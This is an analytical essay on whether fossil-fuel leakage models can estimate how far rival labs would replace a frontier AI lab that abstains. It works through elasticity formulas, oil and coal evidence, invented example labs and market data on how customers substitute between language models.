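# Why fossil-fuel leakage models fit frontier AI badly, and how else to measure replacement

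## The replacement question and the borrowing from climate economics

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached by a given date. The companies and institutes that train such models are called frontier labs, or labs for short. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the best known. The frontier keeps moving, so a lab that stops training stronger models soon falls behind.

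Some of the people who run these labs also fear what they are building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks. He and six other former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021. According to Philipp Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026), they believed that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reached the frontier. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave and why, calls the decision to build a dangerous technology "a calculated bet".

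The bet depends on what would have happened if the lab had stopped or had never existed. Replacement is whatever others do in response to a lab's absence that offsets it. If replacement is nearly complete, an engineer who refuses to work on frontier AI avoids taking part in it but changes almost nothing else. If replacement is small, every frontier lab, including the careful ones, is hastening the thing it warns about.

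The claim has already changed how one lab regulates itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases stronger models. An earlier version committed the company to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In the revised version, Anthropic argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

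### The argument in four premises

Without the particulars of any one company, the argument runs like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming.
2. If we abstain from building it, others will fill the gap.
3. So our abstaining changes little.
4. So a careful builder does more good inside the race than outside it.

In January 2026, Amodei bluntly claimed in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI is coming. He called the recipe "incredibly simple" and thought its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. He dismissed stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, as "fundamentally untenable", though he left room for "a slight moderation". By September he was writing that "we must slow the pace" so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory paper on slowdowns of this kind, reports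 that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the subject. Their support suggests that they think a slowdown is possible.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei, goes further and writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He argues that new technologies follow money, and regulation changes where the money is. This is a good objection to fatalism about the whole industry. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that rivals would replace a single lab that abstains, because a company that abstains does not change the law for its rivals.

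In January, Amodei said that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". He also claimed that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. These claims need different evidence, because a nearby rival with the same suppliers and investors is a much closer substitute for a missing lab than a foreign state under an export ban.

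Rival labs have a reason to press on. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compares their position to the game in which each player does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. A lab can still pause, and Altman says in the same report that a security incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But a lab that eases off for long has to expect that a competitor will not.

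A formal model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives some idea of how much one lab's restraint can achieve. The labs compete for a commercial prize, with the odds depending on who arrives when, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake. When one lab adopts the restraint that would be best for all of them jointly, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way, so the lone lab achieves much less than a common rule would. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed it in real labs. It also fits awkwardly with the idea that rivals fill the gap a restrained lab leaves, because restraint by one lab has a weak effect in the model even though its rivals slow down a little.

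The step from "others will fill the gap" to "abstaining changes little" has its own critics. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the reasoning "fundamentally wrong" because it ignores many actual or possible effects of a lone pause. For example, a leading company that shut down its training runs might alarm a legislature, and an estimate of what its rivals then built would not capture that effect. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* takes the other side. It grants that one lab could pause immediately and alone, but holds that doing so would not create the wider public deliberation that is missing. Neither side has much evidence, since no leading lab has permanently stopped frontier development.

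The four premises also leave out the possibility that a lab may speed up the race by joining it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges this danger and commits the company to "make every effort to avoid a scenario" in which research done for safety's sake hastens the deployment of dangerous technology. If a lab's entry does speed up the race, the frontier without that lab would be further back than its rivals' present position suggests, and abstaining would have made more than a small difference.

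### What "fill the gap" can mean

A lab that withdraws leaves more than one gap, and the argument that others will replace it seems stronger than it is when people confuse one gap with another.

The first kind of replacement is of output, meaning the answers, computer code and hours of AI-agent work that a lab sells. If the lab shuts, its customers may buy the same amount from its rivals, which would fully replace its output. A bank that used the lab's model to summarise contracts, for example, might notice little beyond the change of supplier.

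Capability by a given date is a different question, because the lab with the strongest model can do things that no competitor can do yet. Without that lab, the world would have to wait until another lab could do them. Amodei's "nearly as fast" implies that there would be some wait, but he does not say how long. Anthropic once applied similar reasoning to its own releases. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it after the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. By this reasoning, a release speeds up progress less when public models are already nearly as capable.

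According to the June essay, a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is". Some lab will always be in front, but the new leader might not insist on the same safeguards or turn away the same customers. Dubach recounts that Anthropic refused when the US Department of Defense sought to renegotiate restrictions that kept Claude out of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Another lab in the same position might have agreed to new terms.

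These can vary independently. Rivals could take over all of a lab's customers within a week and still need half a year to match its best model. They could also match the model the same day but release it with weaker safeguards. So we can learn about output from evidence that customers switch easily, but very little about dates or who leads.

The replacement argument requires rivals to match a careful lab in some respects but not others. If rivals would match its output, timing and care, then the lab does neither harm nor good by building. To get from "abstaining changes little" to "a careful builder does more good inside the race", one has to hold that rivals would match the lab's speed but not its conduct. Amodei (2026) supplies the remaining premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that, with a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI, how they build it "matters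 enormously". The replacement argument therefore assumes high replacement of output and capability and low replacement of leadership. Each of those assumptions could be false while the others are true.

### A number between none and all

Climate policy has long faced its own version of "someone else will do it". When a country makes its factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, some production may move to countries that charge nothing, raising emissions there. Economists call this carbon leakage. According to *Carbon leakage and international climate change law*, countries with a carbon price have traditionally given tax exemptions, free emission permits or subsidies to energy-intensive firms at risk, and the European Union is now gradually replacing its free permits with a carbon measure at its border. Researchers have also tried to establish how large the problem is. *Carbon leakage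 in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) pools forecasts and after-the-event measurements for schemes in which firms trade permits to emit.

In the variant closest to the AI case, one oil-producing country leaves some of its oil in the ground and others pump more. The leakage rate is the share of the first country's cut that the others make up, which economists calculate from how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. The cut lowers world oil use by its full amount at a leakage rate of zero, and not at all at 100 percent.

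A replacement rate would make arguments about AI labs more precise. Defenders of a lab tend to say that others would build the same thing anyway, while critics tend to treat the lab as the cause of everything it builds. The true rate could lie anywhere between these extremes, and "changes little" could describe much of that range. If one person thinks rivals would replace 95 percent of a lab's contribution and another thinks 60 percent, they at least know what they disagree about and can look for evidence.

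Writers on AI governance have already begun to borrow from climate economics, though for other purposes. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for the computing that AI companies use, and coins the term "AI leakage" for companies that relocate to escape the cost. Its remedy, also copied from climate policy, is to give the allowances out free. This is leakage in the sense used for factories, where the same firm moves, whereas the replacement question is about how other firms react when one disappears. A World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), also favours permits but warns that the analogy between carbon and computing power "should not be pushed too far", because "compute is not harm".

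That warning points toward the main objection to using a leakage rate for labs, which is that frontier AI, unlike oil, is not a uniform good sold by the unit. A refinery that loses one supplier of a given grade of crude can buy the same grade from another. World oil supply is also the sum of what all producers pump, so each producer's cut counts in proportion to its size. The AI frontier is a maximum, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* defines it that way, as the higher of its two competing firms' capabilities. In such a world, the firm behind could vanish without moving the frontier, however much it was selling, while losing the firm in front would set the frontier back to the other firm's level.

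The deeper mismatch is about harm. A ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, so climate economists can add up tons without tracking who emitted them. The case for a careful lab rests on the claim that it matters a great deal who builds the model. Someone who uses a leakage rate to defend a careful lab therefore has to explain why frontier AI counts as a commodity when calculating the rate but not when arguing that the lab is better than its replacement. There may be an answer, since much of what labs sell is routine work that several models do about equally well, and for that work the comparison with oil could be fair.

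### Three invented labs

A small example with invented labs and figures makes it easier to distinguish output, capability and leadership. Lab S focuses on safety, and Labs A and B are its rivals. All three have been at work for 24 months.

| Lab | Capability level after 24 months | Units of output sold |
|---|---|---|
| S (safety-focused) | 24 | 40 |
| A (rival) | 22 | 40 |
| B (rival) | 18 | 20 |

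The capability scale rises by one level for each month of progress at the frontier, so the leader is at level 24. A unit of output is a fixed amount of model use that customers pay for, and it counts the same whichever lab sells it. That would seem natural to an economist who studies oil, but not to a customer who needs something only a level-24 model can do.

If S were removed, how many of its 40 units would A and B sell instead, and when would anyone reach level 24? A is the obvious candidate to lead, but the table doesn't show what A would do with the lead or how its safeguards compare with those of S.

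It also matters whether S shuts down or never existed. If S shuts down at the end of month 24, A and B keep whatever they have learned from it. If S had never existed, they would have had to find those things out for themselves or do without. A's engineers may have copied a training method that S published, or A's investors may have paid for more chips because S was winning. In either case, A would be below level 22 if S had never existed, and we can't tell how far below by deleting the top row.

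## How a leakage rate is calculated for oil, gas and coal

Economists calculate the leakage rate from responses to price because they cannot observe replacement. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a well in New Mexico. If it stops producing, someone on the other side of the world may pump half a barrel more, but that producer sees only a slightly higher price, and no record connects the two events.

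The calculation is short, and we can apply it to the three invented labs if we treat their output as oil for now.

### One unit less from Lab S

Labs S, A and B together sell 100 units, 40 of them from S, all at the same price. Suppose S sells one unit less. At the old price buyers still want 100 units but only 99 are available, so the price rises. The higher price makes it worthwhile for A and B to sell more, and it leads some buyers to buy less. The price stops rising when the rivals' extra sales and the buyers' cutbacks add up to one unit.

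Two elasticities determine how much of the missing unit rivals supply and how much buyers do without. An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a one percent rise in price. Suppose the rivals' supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is −1 (both figures are invented). A one percent price rise would then add 1.2 units to the rivals' 60 and take one unit off the buyers' 100, closing a gap of 2.2 units. The actual gap is one unit, so the price rises by only about 0.45 percent. A and B sell 0.55 of a unit more, buyers do without the other 0.45, and the leakage rate is 55 percent.

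The general version follows the same steps. Write D(p) for the quantity buyers want at price p, R(p) for the quantity the rivals sell at that price, and q for S's output. The market clears when

D(p) = R(p) + q

Now S cuts its output by a small amount Δq and the price rises by Δp. The rivals add R′Δp and the buyers give up |D′|Δp, where R′ and D′ are the slopes of the two curves and the bars mean that we ignore the minus sign. Together these must equal the cut:

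R′Δp + |D′|Δp = Δq

The leakage rate L is the rivals' part of that sum, and Δp drops out:

L = R′ / (R′ + |D′|)

Slopes are awkward to compare between markets because they depend on the units, so economists replace them with elasticities. If total sales are Q and S's share of them is s, the rivals sell (1 − s)Q. The definition of an elasticity then gives R′ = e_R(1 − s)Q/p and |D′| = |e_D|Q/p, with e_R for the rivals' supply elasticity and e_D for the demand elasticity. Q/p appears everywhere and cancels, which leaves

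L = e_R(1 − s) / (e_R(1 − s) + |e_D|)

With e_R = 2, s = 0.4 and e_D = −1, that is 1.2 divided by 2.2, the same 55 percent.

### Removing Lab S

If S shuts down altogether, the change is too large for the small-cut formula, so we have to solve for the new price. We assume the elasticities stay at 2 and −1 at every price. If p now means the new price divided by the old one, buyers want 100/p units and the rivals sell 60p² units. These are equal when p³ = 100/60, so p is about 1.19.

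The price rises by 19 percent and total output falls from 100 units to 84. Lab A goes from 40 units to about 56 and Lab B from 20 to about 28. Together they replace about 24 of S's 40 units, or 61 percent, and the other 16 are lost. Customers as a group spend the same amount as before and get 16 percent less output.

The rate is higher than 55 percent because S's share shrinks as it cuts. When S cuts its first unit, its rivals hold 60 percent of the market. When it cuts its last, they hold practically all of it, and the formula with s = 0 gives 67 percent. The 61 percent is the average over all 40 units.

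The size of the departing producer matters for the same reason. Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, derived an equivalent formula for forests, where closing one area to loggers leads to more felling elsewhere. They point out that small programmes leak proportionally more than large ones, contrary to the common idea that a small project can ignore leakage. By the same reasoning, a tiny AI lab has the best claim that others would replace its output. The claim weakens as a lab grows, and the labs that make it most prominently are among the largest.

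The formula also shows what must be true for replacement to be nearly complete. For a leakage rate of 95 percent on the first unit S cuts, with everything else as before, the rivals' supply elasticity would have to be about 32 instead of 2, meaning that they could expand enormously at almost no extra cost. Alternatively, the demand elasticity would have to be about −0.06, meaning that buyers barely react to price. A rate of 60 percent needs a supply elasticity of only 2.5. So two people who disagree about whether a lab's output is replaceable can ask how much spare capacity its rivals have and how much its customers would pay. Those questions are easier to answer than whether powerful AI is inevitable.

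### Estimates for oil

Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute report that US environmental reviews often assume that any oil the country doesn't produce would be produced elsewhere, and that economic principles don't support this assumption. Prest and colleagues call the claim extreme and say defenders of domestic drilling have long relied on it. A leakage rate of 100 percent would require either buyers who purchase the same amount at any price or producers who can supply any amount at a constant price. Prest and colleagues find neither plausible for oil.

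Their own estimate starts from a review of published elasticities. For demand, they selected 21 studies, with values from −0.12 to −0.53 and an average of −0.33. For supply, they found only nine, with values from 0.25 to 0.55 and an average of 0.42. They wanted long-run values because drivers need time to change their cars and companies to open new fields. Where a study had measured demand for gasoline, they halved the elasticity because crude oil makes up only about half of the price of gasoline.

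With the averages, the leakage rate is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33), or 56 percent. The share s can be ignored here because one retired field is a negligible part of world supply. To see how much the uncertainty matters, they also drew 10,000 random pairs from the two lists and calculated a rate for each, which gave a mean of 57 percent. Pairing the extremes of the lists gives rates from 32 to 82 percent. The range is this wide even though economists have studied the oil market for decades and it is far more settled than the market for AI.

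The elasticities also go out of date, so Prest and colleagues recommend revisiting them at least every five years, and sooner after an upheaval such as a rapid switch to electric cars. An elasticity for AI output would probably need replacing much more often, since the leading models change several times a year.

A second line of research looks at what oil companies actually do. In *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues used 84 changes in production taxes between 2000 and 2019 (54 increases and 30 cuts). A production tax takes a share of a company's oil revenue whatever its costs, so an increase works like a fall in the price the company receives. Because many companies operate in several countries, the researchers could compare what a company did where the tax changed with what it did elsewhere in the same years.

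They found that a tax rise of one percentage point cut exploration spending by 2.6 percent on average, and that the effect grew over time. Companies also discovered less oil. Output changed detectably at shale and other unconventional deposits, but not at existing conventional fields, where companies have little reason to slow a well once they have drilled it. The researchers found no sign that companies moved exploration from taxed to untaxed countries, so any replacement has to come through the world price.

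To estimate that part, they built a model of the world market from 26,740 fields. They then simulated a 20-point surcharge on top of existing taxes, adopted only by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that produces about 30 percent of the world's oil. Producers outside the group replace 16 to 37 percent of the cut in the first five years and 58 to 82 percent by 2100. The low figure in each range comes from a demand elasticity of −0.5 and the high one from −0.2. Over the whole period the rate is 47 to 73 percent. Even so, the surcharge prevents around two thirds of the emissions that a worldwide surcharge would prevent.

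The rise over time is the part of this result that applies most directly to other markets. At first, rivals can produce more only from capacity they already have, but a few years later they can also use capacity they built because the price went up. So a replacement rate means little without a date, and anyone who says rivals would take over a lab's customers should say by when.

By contrast, Harold Hotelling's 1931 model of exhaustible resources implies that long-run leakage is zero. In the model, owners of a fixed stock eventually extract all of it, and a higher price changes only the timing. If one owner leaves oil in the ground for good, the others may pump theirs sooner, but they can't pump more in total. Prest and colleagues set the model aside because the evidence for it is weak and because it is implausible that all oil will eventually be extracted. AI output doesn't come from a fixed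 stock, so a lab can't use this model to argue that its leakage is zero.

### Cancelling the price rise

Since rivals in these models respond only to price, a policy that leaves the price unchanged should stop leakage. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest, 2022) develops this point for oil. If a country pumps less, the world price rises and other countries pump more. If it burns less, the price falls and other countries burn more, which is also leakage. If it cuts both by the same number of barrels, the two effects on price cancel, and other countries have no reason to change how much they pump or burn. In an article for Resources, Prest illustrates this with cuts of three million barrels a day in both production and consumption.

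Using the averages above, cutting supply alone by one barrel reduces world consumption by roughly 0.44 of a barrel, and cutting demand alone by one barrel reduces it by roughly 0.56. Cutting both by one barrel reduces consumption by a full barrel. In this simple arithmetic, the combined effect is just the sum of the separate effects, although Prest describes the two policies as producing synergies. When both are cut, the price stays the same, so foreign producers and consumers don't offset any of the reduction.

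The equivalent for the labs would be for S to withdraw its 40 units while customers cut their use by 40 units. A and B would then keep selling 60 units at the old price. S could hardly arrange this alone, because most of its customers would want another supplier. A government that restricted both the sale and the use of some kind of AI might come closer.

### Gas and coal

The gas market is harder to treat this way. Much gas travels through pipelines that connect only some countries, so its price differs by region, and Ahlvik and colleagues left it out of their study for that reason. Prest and colleagues also left it out, partly because gas and coal compete for some of the same demand, so a cut in one may raise use of the other. A leakage rate for gas therefore depends on where the cut happens and which other fuels buyers can burn.

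Coal provides a rare case in which a large supplier suddenly disappeared from one market. In late 2020, after a diplomatic dispute, China stopped buying coal from Australia, which had supplied about 26 percent of its imports of thermal coal (burned in power stations) and almost half of its imports of metallurgical coal (used to make steel). *What lessons can Australia learn from China's coal import bans?* (2026), from the University of Queensland's Gas & Energy Transition Research Centre, reports that Indonesia, Russia and Mongolia sold China more coal, Chinese mines produced more, and Chinese consumption did not fall. It finds support for part of the "market substitution argument", used in Australian courts to defend new mines, that if Australia doesn't export the coal, somebody else will.

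The ban is weaker evidence for that than it looks. China refused only Australian coal, and Australian mines remained free to sell to anyone else. China could therefore replace Australia completely as a supplier without the world having to replace Australia's output, because some coal that used to go elsewhere now went to China, and Australian coal could take its place. The researchers also report that coal prices fell while Australian exports stayed low, so something other than the price mechanism in the formula drove much of what happened. The ban does show how quickly a determined buyer can find new suppliers, at least when it also has mines of its own.

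### When the replacement is dirtier

The Chinese power stations replaced Australian coal with Indonesian coal that holds less energy per ton, and the Queensland researchers think this very likely raised emissions. A leakage rate is calculated from tons or barrels, so analysts have to account for this kind of difference separately.

Prest and colleagues do it with one more line of arithmetic. The change in emissions from retiring a barrel is

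−(emissions of the retired barrel) + L × (emissions of the replacing barrel)

They took emissions figures for 586 oil and gas fields, from extraction to combustion. The average barrel accounts for 520 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, and a barrel from the Canadian oil sands for 650. If an oil-sands barrel is left in the ground and average oil replaces 57 percent of it, net emissions fall by about 350 kilograms. If the replacement also comes from oil sands, they fall by only 280. So the source of the replacement matters even for oil, which is about as close to a uniform commodity as large markets get.

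Differences in emissions between barrels don't matter very much, though. At 57 percent leakage, the replacing barrel would have to emit about 1.75 times as much as the retired one before retiring it raised total emissions. The highest-emitting region and oil type in the data emits only about 1.35 times as much per barrel as the lowest, mainly because three quarters of emissions come from the final use of the fuel, which varies little between fields. Emissions fell in almost 99 percent of 1.53 million simulations of different combinations of retired and replacing fields. The exceptions tended to combine a clean retired barrel, a dirty replacement and a leakage rate above about 75 percent.

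The same calculation applies to Lab S. It sold 40 units and its rivals replaced 24, so closing S removes 16 units' worth of harm if every unit is equally harmful. If a unit from A or B does more than about 1.64 times the harm of a unit from S, closing S increases total harm, even though 39 percent of its output is never replaced. This is a better argument for a careful lab than the claim that others would replace everything, because it can hold even when the replacement rate is modest. But it requires a figure for the harm per unit from each lab, which nobody has. For fuels, such figures come from measurements and engineering models of each field.

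Even in climate policy, regulators often lack the emissions figure they need. In *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk*, which is about factories that move production abroad, Fowlie and Reguant explain that policymakers ought to know the emissions of the particular foreign producers who would expand. Those are hard to find out in advance, so regulators generally use the emissions of the domestic industry, which they can measure. This leaves out any difference in emissions between domestic producers and their foreign replacements.

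### What the calculation takes for granted

The leakage formula needs few assumptions about how companies compete. Prest and colleagues assume only that supply curves slope up, demand curves slope down, and both are smooth. But using the result to judge the effect of a producer's absence requires several other conditions, which are reasonable for oil but may not be for frontier AI.

1. The units are identical. A buyer who loses a unit from S is content with one from A, and this is why a single total Q can stand for the whole market. Refineries do prefer certain grades of crude, and there are leakage models for goods that are only partial substitutes.

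2. There is one world price. It reaches every buyer and every rival, and it is the only thing that tells rivals to expand. Regional gas markets already break this condition.

3. Harm is proportional to quantity. Two barrels do twice the damage of one, and a barrel does about the same damage whoever pumps it. The correction for dirtier barrels relaxes the second half of this but keeps the first.

4. Technology is fixed. A and B can produce as cheaply without S as with it, so their supply curve stays put when S goes. This suits a lab that shuts down better than one that never existed. Some leakage models do allow know-how to spread between producers.

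5. Responses are smooth. A small cut causes a small price rise, and a small price rise causes a small expansion. Nothing in the calculation corresponds to a government that bans a model overnight or a group of investors that changes its mind all at once.

6. Nobody wins a prize for being first. An oil company earns the going price whether it opened its field before or after its competitors, and selling the most oil this year does not entitle it to next year's market. A rival that expanded in order to take the lead, at a price that had not moved, would have no place in the formula.

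## Whether frontier models are interchangeable products

The leakage formula assumes that a customer who loses S can buy from A and notice no difference. Fradkin (2025) explains in *Demand for LLMs* that if customers see no difference between large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, labs can compete only on price, and prices fall to the cost of serving the customer. If customers prefer particular models, a lab can charge more than cost and still keep them.

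Economists call products vertically differentiated when all buyers would choose the same one at equal prices, for instance because one model makes fewer mistakes on every kind of task. They call products horizontally differentiated when buyers would choose differently even at equal prices, for instance because one likes how a model writes code and another likes how a different model writes prose.

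Frontier models seem to differ in both ways. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google charged $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also scored higher on a coding benchmark, 72.9 percent against 60.4 for Claude without its reasoning mode. Claude was still more popular in the two coding apps that Fradkin examined. Its users may have valued something the benchmark missed, or stayed for other reasons, such as tools built around Claude.

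### Where the customers would go

The diversion ratio is the share of a withdrawn product's buyers who switch to a particular rival. If S closes and half its customers go to A, the diversion ratio from S to A is 50 percent. The ratios for all of S's rivals add up to the replacement rate for its output, provided the customers who switch keep buying the same amount.

Suppose the three invented labs have 100 potential customers, of whom 20 buy no AI. The other 80 are divided as the output was earlier, so S has 32, A has 32 and B has 16. The simplest economic model of such choices, called the logit, gives each option a score for attractiveness and makes its market share proportional to the score. When S disappears, the other scores stay the same, so its customers divide in the proportions 32 to 16 to 20. That sends 47 percent of them to A and 24 percent to B, and 29 percent stop buying. With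 s for market share, the rule is

diversion from S to A = s_A / (1 − s_S) = 0.32 / 0.68

A and B together pick up 71 percent of S's customers. The calculation holds prices fixed, so it assumes that both labs have the capacity to serve everyone who switches to them.

The logit uses only market shares, which is convenient but can make it badly wrong. Suppose S and A sell closed models, which customers can use only through the lab or its partners. B's model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Customers who chose S may want another closed model, for instance because their company has approved only those. In the logit, they still go to B in proportion to its market share.

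The nested logit corrects this by sorting products into groups and adding a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely products within a group replace each other. At 0 it matches the plain logit, and near 1 almost everyone who leaves a product stays in its group. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, estimated 0.78 for closed and open models. Before S is removed, the closed group is 3.2 times as attractive as not buying (64 customers against 20). With Lisk's estimate, losing S, which is half the group, divides this by 2 to the power 0.22 (1 minus 0.78) and leaves about 2.75. A then attracts 60 of the 100 potential customers and B attracts 18, so 89 percent of S's customers went to A.

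The plain logit can also overestimate replacement. Suppose 12 of S's 32 customers use it for work that only a level-24 model can do. Without S, those 12 stop buying, at least until someone else reaches level 24, and only the other 20 divide as the plain logit predicts.

| Assumption about S's customers | Move to A | Move to B | Stop buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| A is a close substitute, B is not | 89% | 5% | 6% |
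| 12 of the 32 need a level-24 model | 29% | 15% | 56% |

The market shares are the same in all three rows, but the replacement rate is 71 percent in the first, 94 percent in the second and 44 percent in the third. Working out how replaceable a lab is therefore requires knowing what its customers would choose instead, as well as its market share.

Lisk's estimate is a start, but it depends on several choices. The data cover 27 weeks of 2025 and 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Labs rarely change the price of an existing model, so Lisk had to combine the models into 20 broader products, such as one company's flagship models, to get enough price variation to study. A one percent price rise for one product raised the use of others in its group by about 0.126 percent on average, about 15 times the 0.008 percent increase for products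 in the other group.

Lisk also had to assume what share of potential customers use none of these models, and chose half. If that share is 60 percent instead, the closeness figure rises from 0.78 to 0.92, and at two thirds Lisk's model breaks down. The groups are also an assumption, and *Demand Models for Market-Level Data with Closed-Form Inverses* (2026) explains that choosing them restricts which substitutions the estimate can show. Lisk's two groups can't show whether Claude users regard Gemini as a good substitute or merely as the nearest closed one.

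### What happens when a new model arrives

Labs seldom withdraw a popular model, so economists have mostly studied releases. If customers switch from an old model to a new one, the two must be substitutes. Fradkin followed daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and looked closely at three releases.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as use of the new model rose, but Fradkin saw no clear change for competitors such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them lost users at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also spread quickly in the spring without visibly displacing other models. Fradkin concludes that Sonnet models replace each other and that the Gemini models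 enlarged the market.

He acknowledges limits to this evidence. A before-and-after comparison works only if nothing else of similar size happened in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter. Much of OpenRouter's traffic comes from developers of coding tools and role-playing chatbots, and it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. The first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was also free and had usage limits, so its release was not an ordinary product launch.

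The Claude release shows that the first choice of many Claude 3.5 users was another Claude model, but it doesn't show where they would have gone if Anthropic had vanished. They might have moved contentedly to Gemini, or they might have given up. A withdrawal, such as the 19 days in June 2026 when customers could not use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, would be more informative about replacing a lab.

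Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the work to more releases and to data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Claude 4 Sonnet again took usage mainly from the previous Sonnet, although many customers kept using the older model. Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from Elon Musk's xAI, quickly won a large share of OpenRouter's traffic. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, which summarises a workshop where Fradkin presented the findings, describes the Grok model's adoption as rapid "with minimal displacement of other models". Its rivals lost share because total traffic grew, while their volume hardly changed.

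These studies also found that a leading model usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten most used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, and none of them had existed in February. So customers do switch quickly, but often to a newer model from the same lab or to one that suits a new use.

### What customers pay and what they stick with

If models were commodities, a seller who raised its price a little would lose nearly all its customers. Demirer and colleagues measured something close to this by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. A host that raised its price by one percent lost about 1.1 percent of its use.

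That figure applies to hosts of one identical model, not to the elasticity between Anthropic's and Google's models. The researchers could not estimate the latter this way because closed models cost almost the same everywhere and their prices rarely change. A price rise across the whole market would have a smaller effect than a rise at one host, whose customers can go to another. The response is surprisingly weak even between hosts that offer the same parameters. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many customers, so the model is only part of what they buy.

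When Demirer and colleagues compared different models without allowing for quality, their estimate fell to about 0.55, because better models cost more and people use them more. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, infers from a similarly weak relation between price and use that models are "not yet a commodity". The conclusion may be right, but this evidence for it is poor, because demand for oil is also inelastic and oil is a commodity.

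Fradkin found a mix of models inside every app he looked at, but an app has many users who can each pick a favourite, so firms' habits are more informative. In the Azure data, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, though the share using several doubled in two years, from about 25 to 50 percent. Most firms with several models gave more than 90 percent of their use to one of them. A firm that runs everything on one model would have to do some work to leave it, even if another model were just as good. Azure offered mainly OpenAI models in those years, so its customers' loyalty may partly reflect their limited choice.

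Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet most customers still chose closed ones. They write that the open share of tokens stayed below 30 percent, although their weekly series climbs to 45 percent in August 2025 before falling to 25 percent by December. They concluded that closed and open models differ in ways the benchmarks do not measure. The 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, keeps the main findings that no model dominates across uses and that open models cost about 90 percent less.

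### The case that models are becoming commodities

The same researchers supply the best-known evidence for the other side. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Falling prices do not by themselves show that models are interchangeable. The journal article, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, attributes the decline to models needing less computation for the same results, more efficient hardware, and competition between labs. The first two would lower prices even if there were only one seller. The average price per token also stayed fairly stable through 2025 because firms, evidently willing to pay for quality, used the savings to move to better models.

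Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models on OpenRouter accounted for 80 percent of tokens on average and more than 95 percent of revenue. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones but scored only about 10 percent higher on benchmarks, and open models matched a new closed model within three to six months. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would fall by over 70 percent if everyone using a closed model that cost more and scored worse than an available open model switched to the open one. They estimate that such switching across the whole market would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025.

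The dollar figure is uncertain, because OpenRouter handles just under one percent of the market and other methods of scaling up gave totals from $20.1 to $48.3 billion. How fully cheaper models would replace closed ones depends on why the customers didn't switch. If they stayed out of habit or because they had never compared models, shutting down their lab would force them to try a cheaper model, and most would probably find that it did the job, so replacement would be almost complete. If they stayed because the closed models did something that benchmarks miss, many would end up with a worse product and some would stop buying. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models among the possible explanations, but they can't tell from their data which ones apply. MIT FutureTech, puzzled that older models keep users on a marketplace where changing takes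 almost no effort, suggests that testing a new model may be more of a burden than it appears.

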